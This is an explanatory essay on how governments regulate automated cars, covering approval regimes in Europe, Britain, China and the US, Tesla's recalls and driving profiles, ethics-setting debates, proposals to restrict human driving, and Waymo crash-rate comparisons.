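The European Union, Britain and China rely less on makers' own certificates. In 2022, the EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A national authority examines the maker's safety documents and safety management procedures, and the vehicle must pass tests on a track and on the road. The original rules allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, an even lower limit than the American one.

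Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorize vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government has aimed to start the full system in the second half of 2027. China's industry ministry decides which models may drive themselves. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 cars, each for particular roads and up to a set speed.

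An authority that approves cars before sale can weigh many kinds of evidence, including how a company investigates its failures, without reducing them to a test that the maker could run alone. It can therefore regulate automated driving more easily before anyone has devised a complete test. However, this approach relies heavily on the examiners' judgment, and a cautious authority may keep out a car that would have saved lives.

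Passengers in Austin could ride in the Cybercab before NHTSA had asked how Tesla certified it. In Europe, an authority would have had to settle the dispute before they could ride. People who expect driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers will worry more about the European delay, but those who share the road with a new system they never chose to try have better reason to prefer having the dispute settled first.

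### Bills in Congress

Congress could raise the exemption limit itself. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed the bill. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, another House bill, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

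The draft BUILD 250 Act, which a House committee released in May 2026, contains a similar idea, according to Baker Donelson. Makers would have to show that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. They would describe its sensors and backup systems, where it can operate, how they tested it, and how it detects pedestrians and stops safely when something fails. The draft covers commercial vehicles such as trucks, so it would not settle the rules for family cars.

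After Zoox's exemption in July, the law firm wrote that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. The limit was still 2,500 in September, when Axios contrasted Zoox's position with Tesla's.

A safety case would cover how the car drives, which the exemption test leaves out. But the manufacturer writes it, and someone has to judge whether it is convincing. If Congress only required companies to keep a safety case on file, the requirement would add little to self-certification. If NHTSA could reject weak cases, the United States would move closer to the European system, and the agency would need many more experts.

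### Should the old rules go before new ones exist?

Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, argues that for a vehicle no human will ever drive, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls." The law firm Crowell & Moring adds that a pedal could be dangerous, because a passenger might press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated system. Neither the firm nor NHTSA, in its announcement, says how often passengers do this in automated cars that still have pedals, so this argument is weaker than the one that nobody needs the pedal.

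Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe." That claim is too broad for Waymo, which has published crash rates well below those of human drivers, but it was a fair criticism of Tesla's Cybercab, which had not yet carried a paying passenger. Because there is no federal standard for driving, NHTSA does not require Waymo or Tesla to prove that their cars are safe before carrying the public.

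Keeping the pedal requirement would do little to solve this, because a brake pedal in an empty car does not protect pedestrians. The requirement also restricts the wrong companies, since a company may operate any number of cars that drive badly if they have steering wheels, but needs an exemption for cars without them, even if they drive well.

But the old standards give NHTSA some leverage. Zoox accepted conditions on remote assistance, weather and monthly reporting because it needed an exemption. Once the standards change, the next company can build the same vehicle without accepting these conditions. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a broader scheme, under which companies would have volunteered for closer oversight and could have received exemptions in return.

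The agency withdrew that voluntary program on June 26, 2026, the same day it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement. It expected few companies to join, because the industry thought the benefits didn't justify the reporting burden. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, had wanted the program to be mandatory. The industry's lack of interest is a good reason to abandon a voluntary program, but it doesn't show that oversight is unnecessary.

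NHTSA could still order a recall when a computer drives dangerously. Recalls may work better for driverless taxis than for ordinary cars, because a taxi company can update or park its whole fleet at once. States can also restrict where automated cars operate. But the agency usually finds a defect only after something has gone wrong, and state rules vary.

It would be better to drop the pedal requirement and apply conditions like those NHTSA set for Zoox to every driverless car, including those with steering wheels. Passengers could then choose new kinds of vehicle, and all companies would have to report how their driverless cars drive. Congress would probably have to authorize this, since NHTSA can impose such conditions on Zoox only because the company asked for an exemption.

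For private buyers, the dispute is still mostly about future cars. WardsAuto reported that the Cybercab was not on sale when Tesla put it into service. If makers sell such cars, a blind buyer may prefer extra space to a steering wheel, while others will want to drive occasionally. Dropping the requirement helps both groups only if makers offer cars with and without steering wheels. A maker may offer only one version if it is cheaper to build, leaving buyers with no more choice than they had under the requirement.

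Manual controls are also useful in an emergency. A firefighter can drive a stalled car out of the way if it has a steering wheel; otherwise, the car must wait for remote help or a tow truck. A passenger who smells smoke or sees floodwater ahead may need to stop the car at once. Sidley points out that NHTSA takes no position in its proposal on how a passenger should be able to order a stop or how the car should respond. The agency could require a stop button without requiring a brake pedal, but it would have to decide when the car may delay the stop, for example on a railroad crossing or in the fast lane of a highway.

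## How much control owners may have over the way an automated car drives

Carmakers can let owners choose how fast an automated car travels, how closely it follows other cars and how often it changes lanes. These settings are software, so a company can add or remove one overnight in cars people already own. No federal standard covers them. The main limits in the United States are state traffic laws and NHTSA's power to order recalls.

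Most privately owned cars with such settings still need a human supervisor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route, but like the company's simpler Autopilot, it is a driver-assistance system. Tesla also operates taxis without a supervising driver.

### The rolling-stop recall

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of FSD test users software that could roll through stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) explains how it worked. The car went through without stopping only if all of these conditions held:

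- The owner had turned the function on in the FSD profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
- It had a clear enough view.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function, and decided on January 20 to recall 53,822 cars. Claims Journal (2022) reported that Tesla would disable the function with an over-the-air update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Owners who installed the update could not keep the function.

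The recall did not depend on any Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. In *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners, Tesla said it had decided that the cars had a safety-related defect under the Safety Act. The software had worked as Tesla designed it, and owners had chosen to turn it on. A deliberate feature can therefore count as a defect, so NHTSA has some control over software settings without having to write a standard.

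Rolling stops were a danger to people the car had failed to detect, since it rolled only when it detected nobody. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from them, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that there had been no safety issues. At 5.6 mph, a car that brakes hard stops in little more than a foot, or in about five feet if the software takes half a second to react. A full stop, however, gives the cameras more time to find a cyclist behind a parked van and the cyclist more time to get clear. That protection seems worth the second or two that owners lost at each intersection.

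### From rolling stops to "Mad Max"

Tesla continued to offer driving profiles after the recall. In October 2025 it introduced one called "Mad Max", a name it had used in 2018 for a lane-changing setting. In the new profile, the car drives faster and changes lanes more often than in "Hurry", previously the fastest. Drivers who want a calmer ride can choose "Standard", "Chill" or "Sloth".

Drivers soon posted videos of cars in "Mad Max" mode going well over the speed limit. That month, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information and that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That position is hard to reconcile with the rolling-stop recall, since a human was responsible for supervising those cars too.

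One good reason to treat the two cases differently is that drivers can already set ordinary cruise control above the limit in almost any car, while ordinary cars do not roll through stop signs by themselves. But with cruise control the driver chooses the exact speed, whereas "Mad Max" leaves it to Tesla's software, so the driver may not know in advance how far over the limit the car will go.

Driving ten miles at 80 mph instead of 65 saves the owner only one minute and 44 seconds, but the car carries 51 percent more kinetic energy into any crash. It also travels 235 feet, compared with 191 feet at 65 mph, in the two seconds a supervising driver might need to notice a mistake and respond. Other people on the road bear part of this added risk, so the owner's choice creates an externality.

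### The investigations in late 2026

NHTSA's largest investigation of FSD concerns traffic violations. In October 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas, which could lead to a recall. According to a Xinhua story carried by 新浪汽车, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the incidents, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, the agency had opened a separate investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

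Running a red light is an error that no owner asked for, so these cases are weak evidence against fast profiles. To find out whether a profile makes such errors more common, NHTSA would need to know which profile each car was using and how many miles people drive in each.

Reports of deaths continued in 2026. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reported that a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's own data confirmed driver assistance was engaged. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November that they had found three more such crashes in federal filings.

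Federal reporting rules count a system as "engaged" if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, since the driver may have taken over before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA is also investigating that crash. The other cases are hard for the public to judge because the federal records are redacted.

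NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos and reported no crashes. On October 9, 2026, the agency began reviewing the claim, which covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab taxis, to decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. If the claim is right, NHTSA cannot give the answer it gave about "Mad Max", because the taxis have no supervising driver and the company that operates them has to answer for their speed.

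### Rules on the driver's attention

A supervising driver can correct fast or careless driving by the car only while watching the road. Carmakers check this with sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel and cameras that track the eyes.

No American standard requires such monitoring. The 2021 infrastructure law ordered research on it, and NHTSA has otherwise relied on recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars because Autopilot might not do enough to prevent misuse, and added warnings through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. It opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because owners had to opt in to some of the changes and could easily reverse them.

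Tesla has since relaxed its monitoring in at least one respect. Musk said in December 2025 that the latest FSD would let drivers text, depending on surrounding traffic, although nearly every state bans texting while driving.

Europe has binding rules for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires the car to warn a driver who looks away for about five seconds, escalate the warnings, and then slow to a stop if the driver does not respond. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. The European Union's separate distraction warning, which also applies to ordinary driving, comes after three and a half seconds at higher speeds, but drivers may switch it off.

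China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance" in September 2025 and planned to apply it to newly approved models from January 1, 2027. The term covers systems like FSD, which a human must still supervise. Under the draft, cars must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and must temporarily disable the system for drivers who keep ignoring warnings.

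Drivers who look away from an automated system that needs supervision put other people at risk. Some owners will resent having to stay attentive, because the chance to relax is much of what they paid for. A carmaker that wants to let them look away can build a system that does not need supervision, and take responsibility for how it drives.

### Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

A speed profile mainly changes how much risk a car creates, but carmakers could also offer a setting that changes who bears that risk. It might let the owner choose whether the car protects its passengers however much this harms others, or treats everyone's life equally. Carmakers do not sell cars with this setting, but philosophers and psychologists have studied it closely, usually by imagining a crash in which somebody must die.

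The best-known evidence comes from six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016).

| Survey | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
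| 3 | 259 | Median likelihood of buying, out of 100, was 19 for a car that minimizes deaths and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | A car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points out of 100 for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
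| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it |

People thus approved of cars that minimize deaths and wanted others to have them, but preferred that their own car protect them. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with a family member. Most still rated the sacrifice as moral, but they did not want to buy a car that would make it.

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring automated cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people could increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose automated cars would save 10,000 lives a year once they were common, and the rule would save another ten a year. A one-year delay would then cancel a thousand years of benefit from the rule.

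The drop from 59 to 21 probably exaggerates the effect on sales. The respondents had just imagined a car killing them, sometimes with their own child inside, and most car buyers would never think about such a crash. The respondents were also paid 25 cents each and were not a representative sample. Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes at the start of a new public debate may not last.

### The case for one mandatory setting

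The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that government should impose a single setting on every car, and that even selfish people should want it to. They reason that owners who may choose face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by protecting themselves, whatever others choose, but everyone ends up worse off than if all the cars had minimized harm. Hübner and White (2018) summarize this argument in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* and then criticize it.

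Pan (2022) summarizes a numerical example in *Autonomous cars* in which two people ride in one car and one in the other, each person is equally likely to be in any seat, and everyone in one of the cars must die. If both cars minimize harm, the person riding alone dies. If both are selfish, neither gives way and chance determines which car's occupants die, so an average of 1.5 people die.

The same assumptions give the chance of death for one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna:

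| | Other car minimizes harm | Other car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimizes harm | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna's car is selfish | 17% | 50% |

If only Johanna's car is selfish, she is safe when she rides in the fuller car and has a 50 percent chance of dying when she rides alone. If only her car minimizes harm, she always dies when alone and has a 50 percent chance of dying in the fuller car. The selfish setting lowers her risk whichever setting the other car uses, but her overall risk is 50 percent if both cars are selfish and 33 percent if both minimize harm. A mandate that removes the selfish option therefore leaves her safer than if both cars used it.

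The argument depends on everyone being equally likely to be in any position. Someone who always drives alone would lose every encounter with a fuller car under the mandate, but only half of them if all cars were set to protect their own occupants. They therefore have a selfish reason to oppose the mandate. Pedestrians have the opposite interest, since they have no setting of their own and gain whenever cars give more weight to their safety.

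Hübner and White object on moral grounds. They compare the argument to the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by John Harris in which a computer picks a healthy person at random for doctors to kill so that their organs can save two or more patients. Everyone's chance of survival rises, yet most people find the scheme monstrous. Similarly, a car programmed only to minimize deaths might swerve onto a sidewalk and kill one bystander to save two people in its path. Hübner and White would still have cars minimize harm, but with limits that protect people not already involved in the crash.

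Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both personal and mandatory settings because either would let a car use one person merely as a means of saving another. He cites a 2017 report by a German government commission, which found it impermissible to sacrifice one person to save several. But leaving out the setting does not make a car neutral because, as Hübner and White point out, it will react in some way to an unavoidable crash even if its programmers never planned for one.

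Germany has adopted a limited mandatory rule. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires cars to give human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable, and prohibits them from weighing people by personal characteristics such as age. The law does not specify how much risk a passenger should bear to protect a pedestrian.

### An adjustable setting

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger choose how the car weighs its passengers' safety against other people's. The simplest version of their knob has three settings, which put other people first, treat everyone equally or put the passengers first. A parent could turn it toward protecting the passengers when a child is on board.

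The case for the knob is partly legal. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer who makes that choice in advance is in no danger and so might not be excused. The knob returns the decision to the person whose life is at stake. That person could still have to pay damages, and the maker could be liable if the knob allowed an illegal choice.

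In a more realistic version, the passenger sets the weight of each life, and the car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of death. Suppose the passenger's life counts for 0.6 and a pedestrian's for 0.4. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, the weighted risk of staying on course would fall to 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

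Contissa and colleagues accept that the law would have to limit how selfish a car's settings could be. If a passenger valued their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose the passenger to a 2 percent chance of dying. Contissa and colleagues also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

A higher premium would address part of Gogoll and Müller's objection, because owners would pay for the risk they impose on others. But it would deter few owners if these crashes are as rare as most people assume. If selfish settings caused one extra death a year for every million cars, covering the full $14.2 million value of a statistical life would cost only $14.20 per car per year. A legal limit on the knob would do more to prevent selfish settings, but tightening it would bring the proposal closer to a mandatory setting.

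### Small risks in ordinary driving

Both proposals start from a kind of crash that hardly ever happens, because a car with time to identify and compare its possible victims usually has time to brake. Hübner and White report a related objection by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, that outcomes are known with certainty in the thought experiments but are only probable in real crashes.

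However, cars constantly distribute risk through their speed, the gap they leave and their position in the lane. One example is a car passing a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. The figures below are invented, but they show how a very small choice can matter.

| Deaths per 100 million passes | Car keeps its position | Car moves a foot away from the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 4 | 2 |
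| People in the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

A car programmed to weight everyone's lives equally moves over, but one programmed to weight its passengers' lives three times as heavily as other people's stays where it is, because the total weighted risk is 7 if it stays and 8 if it moves. The difference on any one trip is far too small to notice, but over ten billion passes it comes to 100 deaths.

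Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting also applies to ordinary driving, and is in some ways stronger there. People trade risk against travel time on every trip, and many of them drive on some days and walk or cycle on others, so they have reason to want every car to drive considerately. But the rule can't simply be "minimize harm", because a car that followed only that rule would drive very slowly or stay parked. Regulators would also have to decide how much risk a minute of travel time is worth. Governments already make a rough version of that decision when they set speed limits.

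The weighted version of the knob suits ordinary driving better than the three-position one because it works with probabilities. Its weakness is that few owners could say whether they wanted a cyclist's life to count for 0.4 or 0.3, and they would never see the effect of their choice. Insurers could see it, because small differences in how cars drive would show up across thousands of claims.

People may also be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed people graphics of traffic situations and asked how an automated car should move. Respondents were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit others, and the researchers suggest that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found may be milder in ordinary traffic. The survey did not test whether people would buy a car that drives this way, but it gives some reason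 to doubt that a rule on safe distances would deter buyers.

Tesla's profiles are the closest equivalent to an ethical knob in cars now on the road, although they trade safety for time rather than one life for another. If regulators set minimum gaps and clearances and required cars without a supervising human to obey the speed limit, owners could still choose the route, how briskly the car accelerates and any reasonable lower speed. Strict adherence to the speed limit would have drawbacks where most traffic moves faster, and cars would have to read limits far more reliably than European speed assistance does.

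## Proposals to require automated driving or restrict human driving

Limits on how an automated car may drive still leave its owner free to take the wheel. Some people think that this freedom should end once the computer is the safer driver. Elon Musk predicted in 2015 that governments might ban human driving, because "you can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine", and he expected the switch to automated cars to take about 20 years, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015). A ban is the harshest of four proposals:

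- Require the capability in new cars. Every new car would have to be able to drive itself, but its owner could still choose to drive. Buyers would lose the option of a cheaper car without the system.
- Require its use on some roads. The computer would have to drive on highways or in city centers, for example, and people could drive elsewhere. Owners of older cars would have to stay off those roads.
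- Charge human drivers more, through a tax or higher insurance premiums. People who valued driving enough could pay to continue.
- Prohibit human driving on all public roads.

Lawmakers could also combine a requirement for automated driving with a restriction on human driving. They might require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls, which would reverse the current American rule that a car must have a brake pedal. Or they might ban manual driving on public roads in any car that can drive itself. That ban would give people who like driving a reason not to buy such a car.

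Bills such as the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would make it easier for companies to put automated cars on the road, but would not require anyone to use one.

### The argument from harm to others

*When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), by the Australian philosophers Sparrow and Howard, makes the best-known argument for banning human driving. They accept that people may risk their own lives, but think the right to endanger others is much weaker. Society tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because car travel has required it, but outlaws drunk driving because drivers can easily avoid that danger. Sparrow and Howard argue that once computers can drive with less risk to other people, human drivers will be putting others at unnecessary risk. By the same reasoning, companies should not sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers.

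Müller and Gogoll, who also argued for a mandatory ethics setting, reach a similar conclusion in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020). They would ban human drivers from regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer, with a compromise for people who enjoy driving. They reject the idea that the risk from each driver is too small to matter, and say that people accept such risks only in return for some benefit. For most people today, that benefit is presumably being able to travel by car themselves. If automated cars offered the same travel with less risk, people would no longer have that reason to tolerate human drivers.

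This is an unusual view. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* points out that most philosophers assume driving is permissible, and would sooner reject an ethical theory than accept that it forbids driving. But they formed that view when every car needed a human driver. *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* (2025) argues that if driving is or becomes wrong, it is only because a less harmful alternative exists. The alternative also has to do the same job, which a driverless taxi may do for a commuter in Phoenix but not for a farmer in Montana.

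The comparison with drunk driving has two weaknesses. A drunk driver can remove the extra danger by waiting or calling a taxi, while a sober driver may have to buy another car to do so. The argument also applies however small the computer's safety advantage is. If every avoidable risk to others were wrong, it would be wrong to drive an old car without automatic braking, or to drive at 60 mph when 55 would be safer.

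Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that governments have not required speed limiters, although these would also save many lives. They answer that the public will see a speed limiter as a restriction and automated driving as an improvement. This may correctly predict how the public will react, but it does not explain why the risk from human driving is wrong while the risk from driving without a speed limiter is not.

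Sparrow and Howard also recognize that a few reckless or inexperienced drivers cause most deaths, so a computer could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose 10 of every 100 drivers cause 60 percent of the deaths. The other 90 then have 44 percent of the average risk, so a computer 40 percent safer than average would still be more dangerous than they are. Sparrow and Howard would introduce automated cars even at that point, because total deaths would fall, and they expect computers to overtake even the best drivers soon afterwards. That is a reasonable argument for selling the cars but a poor one for banning human driving, because a ban would force the 90 safer drivers into cars more dangerous than their own driving.

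### How often Waymo's cars crash

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. About 100 million of those miles were in the previous six months. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, using police records. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to human crash data from the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

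Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts in the table are derived from these. The confidence intervals are calculated from Waymo's own crash counts, so they do not account for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
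| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and injuries to anyone involved. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. The pedestrian and cyclist figures are the most relevant to the argument from harm to others.

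The biggest difference is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) had found the same 96 percent reduction after 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and because it is usually another driver who hits the Waymo from behind, better software in the taxi can prevent only some of them.

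### Evidence from insurers

Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent study is valuable. IIHS published one in July 2026. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. To make the crash counts comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

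Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with about 203 expected for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent). The study included only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers. The researchers made subjective judgments but counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

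The result for injuries is almost identical to Waymo's, though the two comparisons use very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to location, because IIHS averaged the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its taxis work. If Waymo had used the IIHS rate and adjusted it only for unreported crashes, its estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would have been about 64 percent instead of 90. Waymo is right to allow for more dangerous streets, but the estimated benefit in any one city depends heavily on how it does so.

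Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, Waymo had 86 and 90 percent fewer, so the safety equipment in those cars closed very little of the gap.

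### What the crash data cannot show

All this evidence is about one company. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and found that Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, crashed more than four times as often per mile as Waymo. Cruise also did worse than human drivers. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A mandate would apply to every carmaker, including those whose systems perform more like Cruise's than Waymo's.

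There have still been too few deaths to draw a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's cars reduce them. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, about six of Waymo's cars would have been in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A reduction would be statistically significant only if no more than one had been. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not yet driven far enough to make one.

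The comparisons also exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The results may not apply to rural highways, where driving conditions are very different.

About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags also inflate in empty Waymos, and crashes in which airbags inflated fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

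A private owner would also look after the car differently. Waymo maintains its taxis, decides where they operate and has staff who can give remote guidance when the software cannot resolve a situation. An owner might use the car for months with a damaged sensor. The best evidence from privately owned cars is still Maheshri and colleagues' study of driver assistance in Texas, but humans were driving those cars.

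### Should regulators wait for a better system?

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, used a model to compare allowing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo, RAND found that allowing them earlier would prevent more harm.

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose automated cars are 10 percent safer than people for ten years, and a software update then makes them 80 percent safer. Once the government allows them, their share of all driving grows by five percentage points a year. At 2025's level of traffic deaths, allowing them immediately saves about 157,000 more lives over 20 years than waiting ten years. Only about 10,000 of those lives are saved in the first decade. The rest are saved in the second, because far more automated cars are already on the road when the update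 arrives than if the government had waited.

The same calculation would favor an early start even if the cars were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers for the first ten years, but few people would agree to share the road with such cars. The calculation also assumes that early failures do not slow adoption. Since it was made, an Uber test car has killed a pedestrian and a Cruise car has dragged one, and both companies have ended their programs.

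Deciding whether to allow automated cars is easier than it looked in 2017, because Waymo's record means regulators no longer have to decide whether to accept a system that is barely better than a human driver. But a model that supports allowing automated cars early does not show that governments should require them. Waymo's passengers chose to ride, while a requirement would also apply to people who would rather drive themselves.

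### What automation is worth per car

The car in the earlier worked example covers 200,000 miles, with 0.0024 expected deaths over that distance. If automation prevented 80 percent of them, it would save 0.00192 lives, worth about $27,000 at $14 million per life. Avoided injuries would add to this benefit. Discounting would reduce the $27,000 to about $21,000 at 3 percent a year, or $16,000 at 7 percent. For a car that covered only 50,000 miles, the benefit would be $6,700 before discounting. If automation prevented 50 percent of deaths instead of 80, the undiscounted benefit over 200,000 miles would be $17,000.

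A sober, attentive driver gains less from automation than the average driver, and the gain shrinks faster than the driver's risk because the computer is just as likely to crash whoever owns the car:

| Human driver's risk | Expected deaths with the human driving | Deaths prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 0.0048 | 0.00432 | $60,000 |
| Average | 0.0024 | 0.00192 | $27,000 |
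| Half the average | 0.0012 | 0.00072 | $10,000 |
| A quarter of the average | 0.0006 | 0.00012 | $1,700 |

If automation cost $15,000 per car, a mandate would easily pass a cost-benefit test for the average driver but fail it for a driver with half the average risk. Nobody yet knows what a system as good as Waymo's would cost in a family car, including upkeep and remote assistance.

External cost justifies a mandate for only the part of the $27,000 benefit that goes to people outside the car. If they were half of the people saved, that part would be about $13,000. Buyers already have reason to pay for the other half, and for the time they could spend reading or sleeping. Automated cars may therefore sell well without a mandate, as airbags did once people had heard about them.

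### Offsetting behavior when nobody is driving

Offsetting behavior should matter much less in fully automated cars than it did with earlier safety equipment, because the person inside no longer controls the speed or the distance to the car ahead. Maheshri and Winston make this point and add that automated cars will be easier to study, because researchers will no longer have to separate the effect of the equipment from the habits of the people who buy it. Owners will still decide where and when to travel, however, and they could regain some influence over how the car drives if carmakers offered fast driving profiles.

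Other people may still change their behavior. Sparrow and Howard expect drivers to cut in front of automated cars, and pedestrians to step out in front of them, because they know the cars will stop. People may also travel more when they don't have to drive. Waymo says that total driving would have to grow by over 80 percent before its service caused more crashes overall, but this figure is too low. If its cars have 80 percent fewer crashes per mile, each mile of human driving they replace would have to become five miles of automated driving to cancel the benefit. But a taxi trip that replaces a train ride adds some risk, however short the trip.

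Maheshri and Winston think automated cars could nearly eliminate crashes, but they warn against "prematurely requiring" the technology on the basis of flawed or speculative estimates. Waymo's results avoid one fault that they find in seat belt research, because the data include miles driven without a crash as well as crashes. But applying those results to every private car in the country would be the kind of speculation they criticize. Their warning is more convincing here than for automatic emergency braking, because a mandate for automated driving would add the cost of a whole new system, not just an upgrade.

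### Liberty, privacy, dependence and access

Some objections to a ban on human driving would remain even if automated cars were proven safer everywhere. *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* argues that a duty to buy and use an automated car needs extraordinary justification. Showing that doing so is a good choice is not enough, because a duty makes every other choice wrong.

That objection is weaker here than it was for the seat belt interlock, because human drivers endanger others. It still has some force for careful drivers, who would give up more freedom for a smaller gain in safety. Müller and Gogoll would ban human driving only in regular traffic, so people who enjoy driving could still do it on closed tracks. But tracks would not help people who value being able to leave at any hour without asking a company for a ride.

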